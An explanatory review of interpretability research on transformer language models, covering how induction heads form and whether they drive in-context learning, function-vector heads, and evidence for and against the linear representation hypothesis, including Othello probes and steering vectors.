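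In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version of the test on three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built sequences from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as *bca* and *cba*. The token *a* follows *c* in the first chunk and *b* follows it in the second, so a head that copies whatever followed *c* last time will often be wrong. The models still learned to predict these sequences. When the researchers removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little or no effect.

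Some of the induction heads in these models, mostly in later layers, learned over the course of a sequence to attend to the token that had followed *c* in the right kind of chunk. Others, in earlier layers, attended about equally to all the earlier successors of *c*. Saanum and colleagues reproduced their results in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

These ablations show that the heads matter for the task, but not that they perform it alone. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP layer that sits alongside the top induction head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head. An MLP layer is a much larger part of the model than a single head, so the two removals aren't directly comparable, but the result does mean that we can't attribute copying to attention alone.

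The first step of the mechanism has had the least testing in larger models. Saanum and colleagues removed one previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still mostly attended to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right kind of chunk. If the removed head had been the only source of labels, the induction head should have been unable to identify any of these tokens. The researchers concluded that the previous-token head passes on wider context as well as the identity of the last token. Other heads may also have supplied the missing labels, and removing a single head can't show how much each explanation contributes.

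### When the heads form

Induction heads appear suddenly. In Olsson and colleagues' models, they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for the large models was the first 1–2%. The timing is less precise for the large models because the researchers saved only about 15 snapshots of each. As the heads formed, they left a visible bump in the curve of overall prediction error. They also made some predictions worse, as one would expect from heads that copy. The opening of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and the models got worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

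Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment tested whether the heads form late partly because the model must first learn to write the labels. The modified heads replaced the key at each position with a blend of two,

*k*′ⱼ = *s k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. When *s* is small, the key at each position mostly describes the token before it. The transition then came sooner in deeper models and appeared even in one-layer ones, which is strong evidence that the need for labels is what normally rules out induction heads in a single layer.

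Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied the same process mathematically. Their model is given pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and must output that item's label. They simplified the transformer to two attention layers with one head each, and kept each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. If *D* is the length of the vectors, this model has 28*D*² weights, or about 115,000 when *D* is 64. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training can change only 19 combinations of the weights, whatever the value of *D*.

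In the experiments, only three of the 19 grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches, and the third outputs that label. Together, these three form an induction head. When the researchers froze the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly faster. So gradient descent doesn't need other structure to build on to find this mechanism, at least in a model with no MLPs and a task that rewards nothing else.

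For language models, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a simple formula for the timing. They trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per update, *B*) and context lengths (the number of tokens per sequence, *C*), and added Pythia models to reach 7 billion parameters. The number of training tokens before the heads emerge is approximately

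tokens = 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

The formula gives about 46 million tokens for updates of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for updates of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its values correlated with the observed ones at 0.986, and adding model size didn't significantly improve the formula. Repeating six of the configurations with new random seeds gave similar timings.

The formula is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' small models, which were trained on about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192 tokens. It predicts the transition at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but they observed it at 1–3 billion. The formula doesn't account for the rise in their learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain much of the gap.

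Context length also has opposite effects in the two studies. The time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length in Muşat and colleagues' model, but Aoyama and colleagues' models need fewer updates to form one when the context is longer. This is probably because a longer context in the first task only adds wrong pairs to search through, while in ordinary text it also adds predictions to learn from and repeated phrases.

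Induction heads need repetition in the training text to form. Aoyama and colleagues found none in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where a pair of tokens rarely has room to recur. They then kept the batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair. With less repetition, the heads developed more slowly after they appeared, and when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no heads formed.

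## Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that in large models, the mechanism induction heads use to copy repeated text also works on *approximate* matches. If B\* followed A\* earlier in the text and the current token A resembles A\*, the head predicts something that resembles B\*. Such a head could help with translation, for example, by finding the English word that comes next and predicting its French equivalent. They hypothesized that heads like these carry out most in-context learning in large transformers.

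They graded their own evidence for this:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades are lower for large models because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them. The main evidence there is that more than 75% of the final amount of in-context learning appeared in the same short window as induction heads. They noted another possible explanation for this timing. Models may learn in that window to combine heads from different layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. They also considered their argument stronger for that window than for the end of training, since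 a model could acquire new mechanisms later without any change in the in-context learning score.

### What the token-loss measure rewards

That score is *L*₅₀ − *L*₅₀₀, the average prediction error at the 50th token minus the error at the 500th. Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, so their scores were negative. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reversed the sign and called the result the token-loss difference. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the score jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 as the induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

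Copying alone could produce a difference of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying lowers the error on a copyable token by 2 nats, and 10% of tokens are copyable at position 50 and 30% at position 500. The difference is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 nats, even if the model gets nothing else from the longer context. Ordinary text repeats itself a lot. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same passage. When they recalculated the measure using only tokens that a model can't predict by copying, the sudden jump disappeared.

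The measure also doesn't reflect how good a model's predictions are overall. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a "looped" one, which applies some of its layers twice and so has fewer weights. The looped model had a higher error even at the end of the text, but it scored better on the token-loss difference because the gap between the two models was larger early in the text.

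### Function-vector heads

Eric Todd and colleagues, and independently Roee Hendel and colleagues, proposed a different mechanism for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They extracted a vector representing the task, called a function vector, from a model's activations. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the activations while the model reads a prompt with no antonym examples can make the model produce antonyms.

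The heads whose outputs make up these vectors are called function-vector heads. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt used Todd and colleagues' method. For a task such as antonyms, they:

1. averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small";
2. shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task;
3. replaced one head's output on the shuffled prompts with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

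If the probability of "dirty" after "clean →" rises from 5% to 15%, the head's score on that prompt is 0.10.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

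This correlation matters when ablating the heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. None of these tasks were among the 26 used to pick the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads.

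They then repeated the test with "exclusion", in which they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and kept the top induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage. So the damage from removing induction heads in the first test probably came mostly from heads that scored highly on both measures. This may also explain why Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova had earlier found that removing a small share of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

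The comparison isn't entirely even, because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads for their attention on random tokens. We would therefore expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot tasks. The small effect of removing the other induction heads from larger models is more informative. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, which may partly explain why earlier work on small models favoured induction heads.

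Function vectors aren't a complete explanation either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models and found that some of the heads that respond to the answers in a prompt's examples push the model away from the correct answer. Removing the heads that did this raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

Function vectors encode the format of the prompt as well as the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for antonyms from Llama 3.1 70B and added them while the model completed "salty →". The vector from ordinary English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice examples instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A largely separate set of heads represented the relation in much the same way across formats,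 but these heads had less influence on the model's answers.

#### Do they start as induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction.

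Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning induction first may help heads become function-vector heads. If so, induction heads could be a cause of few-shot learning even though trained models no longer need them for it. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and even those that did may not have needed to learn induction first. Yin and Steinhardt also suggested that function-vector heads may combine induction with some other mechanism, and that their induction scores fall as they take on other functions. They thought this explanation fit their ablations less well, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores greatly impaired few-shot learning.

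### Training a model not to copy

Testing the stepping-stone idea requires interfering with induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues tried this directly, without success. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of any head that began to show the pattern, a 160-million-parameter model developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

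They then removed the *incentive* to copy, with a training method called HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. A model normally learns from its error on every token, but HAPAX ignores the error on any token that completes a pair already seen in the passage. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the model still reads the second "cat" and "sat" but doesn't learn from its errors in predicting them. HAPAX ignored the error on 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, the 31.7% mentioned above.

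Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting weights, one normally and one with HAPAX. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and it showed no sudden transition. Of the ten heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

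Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the loss of copying. As a control, the researchers trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

They then gave the two fully trained models 34 "abstractive" tasks, where the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the prompt. For example, it might have to name the capital of Egypt after five examples with other countries. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears in the examples, so the researchers also ran a version where it never did. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for each type of task, with the number of tasks in brackets.

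| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

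The HAPAX model did about as well as the normal model on the standard version of the tasks, and better when the answer was kept out. Both models began to learn the tasks at about the same point in training.

But each version of the test favours one of the models. The standard version favours the normal model because it rewards copying from the examples. One task is to name the instrument a musician plays, with only four possible answers. The normal model got 23.9% right, about chance, and 0% when the correct answer was missing from the examples. The other version rewards not repeating the examples, which HAPAX training encourages. The fairest comparisons are probably word forms and translation, where the answer rarely appears in the examples and the two versions give nearly the same scores. The HAPAX model did better on both kinds of task.

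The HAPAX model did much worse on tasks that require copying. It correctly picked the first of three words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the normal model. Copying is therefore necessary for some few-shot tasks, but the sudden appearance of strong induction heads doesn't seem to be necessary for the others. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for abstractive tasks.

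This is the strongest evidence against the stepping-stone idea, but doesn't refute it, because HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them. The gap in copying was also smaller at the end of training than at step 5,000, so the model seems to have recovered some of the ability. Perhaps weak induction heads are enough for function-vector heads to start developing. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored near-repeats such as the same word with and without a leading space, reduced repetition accuracy by 89%. That model's accuracy on abstractive tasks was only 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer kept out. But the stricter version ignored more than half of all tokens, so the model may have had too little to learn from.

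The main comparison also rests on one training run for each method, and accuracy was low on many tasks even for the normal model. Two more pairs of runs, with different random seeds and hardware, showed similar patterns, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. In that larger pair, the HAPAX model scored 25.2% and the normal model 23.0%. With the answer kept out, the scores were 30.3% and 18.4%. Nobody has run the experiment on a model close to the size of those that companies deploy.

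### Training a model to copy more

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran roughly the opposite experiment. They mixed short copying exercises into the early training of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated once. For other models, the second copy was reversed, or the training included both kinds of exercise. Every model of a given size used the same amount of compute, so the exercises replaced some ordinary text. The comparison therefore tests whether, for a fixed amount of compute, practice at copying improves few-shot learning more than additional ordinary text does.

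Training models partly on copying did not improve their in-context learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best copy-trained model at each size scored within 0.3 percentage points of the normally trained one. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, the normally trained model was clearly better at a billion parameters. Copy-trained models were also worse at predicting ordinary text at every size, perhaps because they had seen less of it.

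The two smaller copy-trained models developed slightly more induction heads than the normal models, and in earlier layers. But at a billion parameters, the normal model had 12 heads with a positive induction score, while the best copy-trained model had six. The experiment is weak evidence on whether extra induction heads would help at that size, because copy training didn't produce any.

Sabry and Belz then removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer. In the normal billion-parameter model, accuracy on the simpler few-shot tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads. In the model trained on forward copying, it fell by 14.5%, compared with 2.6% for random heads. The gap between the two models was larger at 0.13 billion parameters, but removing random heads at that size raised the normal model's accuracy by 17.0%, so those results are very noisy.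 Sabry and Belz concluded that the copying exercises created induction heads that the model depended on less. They picked heads by induction score alone, so some of the drop in accuracy may again come from removing heads that also score highly as function-vector heads.

How a model is built also affects how much it relies on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues' comparison included a model that started shallow and was deepened during training by duplicating its layers. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in this model and in the looped one than in the ordinary model. A finding that induction heads hardly matter in one family of models may therefore not carry over to another.

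### Broader definitions of an induction head

Olsson and colleagues made their claim about the token-loss difference, which they chose because it was more general than few-shot learning. Results on that measure favor induction heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models got larger. In Şahin and colleagues' extra runs, the token-loss difference settled at about 0.42 nats in the normal models, while in the HAPAX models it stayed near zero and then became negative. But Olsson and colleagues also expected the measure to track few-shot ability on average, and that expectation has held up badly.

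Ablations may understate what induction heads do, because other heads can take over. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the single strongest induction head from GPT-2 models had a weak or insignificant effect even on copying, the task the head is supposed to perform. Such compensation can't explain much of Yin and Steinhardt's result, though, because they removed up to 20% of a model's heads at once.

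A better defence is that these tests looked for the wrong heads. They identified induction heads by literal copying, while the hypothesis was about approximate matching. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that matched approximately in a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that passed their test for induction heads also attended to the next word in translations between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25% if it had attended to all the lines equally. The researchers hand-picked these few examples and didn't test how much the model depended on the heads.

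Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found stronger evidence in Llama3-70B. They gave the model two sequences that followed the same rule, such as "lamp moon lamp" and "chair rain chair", and an incomplete third, such as "book tree". The answer is "book", but a head that looks for an earlier "tree" would find nothing to copy. The model was right 95% of the time. According to Yang and colleagues, early heads label each word by its role in the pattern (A, B, A), later heads called "symbolic induction heads" predict the next role from the earlier sequences, and a third group retrieves the word that fills it. When they removed the highest-scoring symbolic induction heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In a control experiment, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads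 to get the same effect.

Heads that behaved more like symbolic induction heads tended to have higher function-vector scores (a correlation of 0.82), but there was almost no correlation with scores for ordinary induction (0.13). So function-vector heads may be doing a kind of induction over roles in a pattern instead of tokens. If so, Olsson and colleagues' broad idea could still hold despite Yin and Steinhardt's results. But Yang and colleagues tested one artificial task in one model, and the heads they found were mostly not the ones that copy repeated text. The original hypothesis was attractive largely because researchers could recognise induction heads with a simple test on random tokens and had worked out how they function in small models. Neither is true of the heads that the broader definition would add.

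## Which concepts are stored as directions?

Function vectors suggest that a model can represent a task as a direction in its activations. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to concepts in general, such as the gender of a noun or the location of a city.

The idea that concepts are stored as directions is older than transformers. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in a language model's word vectors, "queen" minus "king" roughly equals "woman" minus "man", so adding "woman" minus "man" to "king" gives something close to "queen". How often such analogies work depends heavily on the words chosen. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in early tests but fewer than 30% in a larger collection.

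### Versions of the hypothesis

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguished the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from the weak form, that some are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because finding many directions doesn't show that a network contains nothing else. For example, a chess program might move its knights correctly through many small mechanisms, without any direction that represents the rule for how knights move.

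A single counterexample would refute the strong form, and researchers have proposed several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form claims only that some concepts are stored as directions, so no counterexample can refute it. One confirmed example makes it true, but it can't be used to predict whether any other concept is stored that way. Lee and colleagues add that examples don't carry over easily between studies or models. "Gender" means the difference between "king" and "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

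They propose that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Let *h*(*x*) be the activation vector for input *x* at that layer, and *y*(*x*) the feature's true value. The model represents the feature linearly if some matrix *W* and vector *b* satisfy

E[ℓ(*W h*(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*))] ≤ ε

where the average is over the dataset, ℓ measures the probe's error and ε is the largest average error the researcher will accept. If ℓ counts wrong answers and ε is 0.05, a linear probe must be right at least 95% of the time. That can turn out to be false, which is an improvement on the weak form. But the condition doesn't require a null baseline. If 96% of the inputs have the same label, a probe that always gives that label will pass.

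The condition also covers only whether a linear representation forms. According to Lee and colleagues, whether the model uses that representation is a separate question, which takes an intervention to test.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, divided the hypothesis differently, into three versions:

- **Subspace:** the differences between pairs such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
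- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

Using the same direction for measurement and intervention requires an extra assumption, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains. An attention head multiplies queries by keys, so if we multiply the first entry of every query by 10 and divide the first entry of every key by 10, the model computes exactly the same thing. A steering vector of (1, 1) for the queries becomes (10, 1) in the new units, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same reading. The two vectors were identical before the change and are 79 degrees apart after it, so the angle between them depends on the choice of units, not on what the model computes.

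### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict which moves were legal, with no description of the board. They could read the state of the board from the model's activations with a non-linear probe, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like a counterexample to the linear hypothesis.

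Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same eight-layer network with different labels. They labelled each square by whether it held one of the current player's discs ("mine"), one of the opponent's ("yours") or none, instead of by whether it was black, white or empty. The table gives the share of squares that each probe classified correctly.

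| Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy. This baseline is harder to beat than linear probes on an untrained network, which scored 34–37%.

The labels matter so much because a linear probe can compute only weighted sums. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. The colour of a disc is then *m* × *t*, where +1 means black. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals this product, but a non-linear probe can compute it.

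Even the 75% accuracy probably reflects little information about colour. About 30 of the 64 squares are empty on average over a game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour at random for the other 34 would get (30 + 17) / 64, or about 73%, right.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these directions. They flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. But in the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network seems to also have another way of finding legal moves.

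The same activations look linear or non-linear depending on the labels, and Nanda and colleagues published the new labels after the old ones had failed. The new labels deserve much more confidence than a better probe score alone would justify, because they led to further predictions that could have failed. The interventions worked, and some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves while others attended only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports 90.8–99.5% accuracy for "mine" and "yours", and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network.

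### The causal inner product

Othello has a known board to check against, but language has no such list of true features. Park and colleagues instead defined concepts by pairs of words that differ in one respect. A language model gives each word a vector γ and compares it with the final activation vector λ. A word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ), so the log odds of two words are

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

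If the difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to that between "woman" and "man", and likewise for every other such pair, then one direction works as a linear probe for gender, so the subspace version implies the measurement version. Park and colleagues also proved a link to intervention. Adding a vector to λ changes gender alone if the vector has a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language.

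The units problem appears here too. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix *A* and every λ by the inverse of *A*'s transpose, no probability changes, but the angles between concepts do. Park and colleagues therefore looked for a way of measuring angles that makes independent concepts perpendicular, which they call a *causal inner product*. They estimated one from the vocabulary:

⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *b*

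Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Using its inverse amounts to "whitening" the space, or rescaling it so that the vocabulary spreads out equally in every direction. After this rescaling, the probe and the steering vector for a concept point the same way, so researchers can calculate a steering vector from word pairs alone. The formula assumes that knowing a random word from the vocabulary is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Other inner products also meet the conditions, and Park and colleagues said they had no principle for choosing among them.

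"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including gender, verb forms and pairs of languages. Each concept was represented by a set of word pairs, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. For each pair, the paper estimated the concept's direction from the *other* pairs and checked whether the left-out pair lined up with it better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The pairs lined up substantially better for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The direction for French versus Spanish also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction didn't. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding more of it pushed "king" out of the top five. In a related test, the same vector left the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged.

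#### Nearly everything is nearly perpendicular

Park and colleagues also reported that most pairs of concepts were almost perpendicular under their inner product, as the theory predicts for independent concepts. But random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway. Unrelated components get low composition scores for the same reason.

Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, showed that this result proves little. A follow-up paper had used the same whitening on Google's Gemma-2B to study hierarchies such as "mammal" within "animal". They ran that paper's code on categories that should not show the pattern. Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", were still nearly perpendicular. So were joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and the same pattern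 appeared in an untrained set of word vectors. Whitening contributes to this because it makes the word vectors themselves closer to perpendicular.

This objection defeats the argument from angles but doesn't affect most of Park and colleagues' other evidence. The test on left-out word pairs had a random baseline, and the steering tests measured changes in the model's output. Some of the angles also differed from what random vectors would produce, because the directions for related concepts, such as those about verbs, overlapped noticeably.

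### Final layers and middle layers

Park and colleagues' proofs apply only to the final activation vector, because only there does the model turn activations into probabilities with a dot product. They didn't address earlier layers. Most of the experimental evidence that Lee and colleagues collected is clearest in the middle of the network:

| Concept | Models | Where the evidence is clearest |
|---|---|---|
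| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia | Middle layers |
| Location of places, release dates of books | Llama 2, Pythia | Improves until about halfway, then levels off |
| Liberal or conservative perspective | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | Middle layers |
| Refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three others | Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 13B | Layer 15 in a 28-layer model |

Lee and colleagues also found that reports of non-linear representations most often concern the last layer, the only layer where the theory predicts linear ones. They call this an open problem. The proofs don't cover middle layers, so they don't justify using a linear probe there.

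In an appendix, they suggest that the three versions can be connected without restricting the analysis to the final layer. If *v* is both the probe and the steering vector, adding α*v* raises the probe's reading by α‖*v*‖². This is true, but it assumes that the probe and the steering vector are the same, which Yao and colleagues say needs justifying. It also shows only that the probe's reading will change, not that the model's output will.

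### Tests against chance

Lee and colleagues list only two papers that test the hypothesis statistically, with a null hypothesis to reject. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether a vector for a whole sentence, word or person reflects a list of known attributes. Their sentences were 2,458 requests, such as one for an adventure film at a particular cinema, with labels from a set of 47 concepts like "genre" and "location". The null hypothesis was that the labels were unrelated to the vectors. To simulate it, they shuffled the labels among the sentences 100 times.

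They first looked for weighted sums of the labels that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the vector's entries. For sentence vectors from SBERT and an OpenAI embedding model, the correlations were significantly higher than with shuffled data (*p* < 0.01). The same was true when they compared vectors representing people's taste in films with each person's age, gender and occupation.

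Shuffling destroys every relationship between labels and vectors, so even a slightly linear relationship would be enough to reject this null hypothesis. Guo and colleagues used a stricter test. They gave each concept its own vector, left out one combination of concepts at a time, and predicted the average sentence vector for that combination by adding the vectors of its parts. This additive structure became stronger during training and in deeper layers, then declined at the top layer, which fits the pattern in the table above.

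*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a network that learns to classify recovers the underlying factors of its inputs up to a linear transformation. According to Lee and colleagues, the accompanying test used photographs that people had labelled for properties such as the size or position of the object. Linear probes on the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, predicted these properties significantly better than chance. Some of the information is therefore linearly readable, though a probe can beat chance and still miss most of it.

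A plain sum of concept vectors also ignores order, a limit that neither test addresses. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 have the same sum as those for 2, 7 and 1. Giving every combination of item and position its own direction would fix this, but language would need an enormous number of directions. They propose that networks multiply a vector for the item by a vector for its position, or for its role in a sentence, and add up the products. Given the role, a fixed linear map can recover the item, so linear probes still work.

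In small networks that copied or reversed six-number sequences, Zhang and McCoy replaced the internal state with this reconstruction, and the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the same scheme explained more than 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. These sentences all had the same structure, so it's unclear how well the scheme would work on ordinary text.

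### Training frequency

Some relations are linear in a model and others aren't, even when the model has learned both well. Evan Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map could take a country to its capital, but not a company to its CEO. Here the claim is that

*h*(object) ≈ *W h*(subject) + *b*

where *h*(subject) comes from an earlier layer, *h*(object) from the last one, and *W* and *b* are the same for every pair. This is more permissive than the claim about "king" and "queen", which is the special case where *W* changes nothing and *b* is the constant difference.

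*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied two models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The more often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text, the more linear the relation tended to be in the models. This held throughout training, so it wasn't only a result of the models becoming more capable.

Frequency is the best-supported condition so far for when a linear relation forms, but the evidence is a correlation. Countries and capitals also differ from companies and CEOs in other ways, such as how rarely capitals change. Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust training data to reach particular frequencies. Training otherwise identical models on such data would test whether frequency is the cause.

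### Where steering works

Steering is the most direct test of whether a model uses a direction, and its results are uneven. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. As in the refusal example, each steering vector was an average difference in activations, here between Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations for answers that showed the behaviour and for answers that didn't. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviours. Earlier work by Daniel Tan and colleagues found that some behaviours couldn't be steered at all, and that vectors often failed when the prompt changed.

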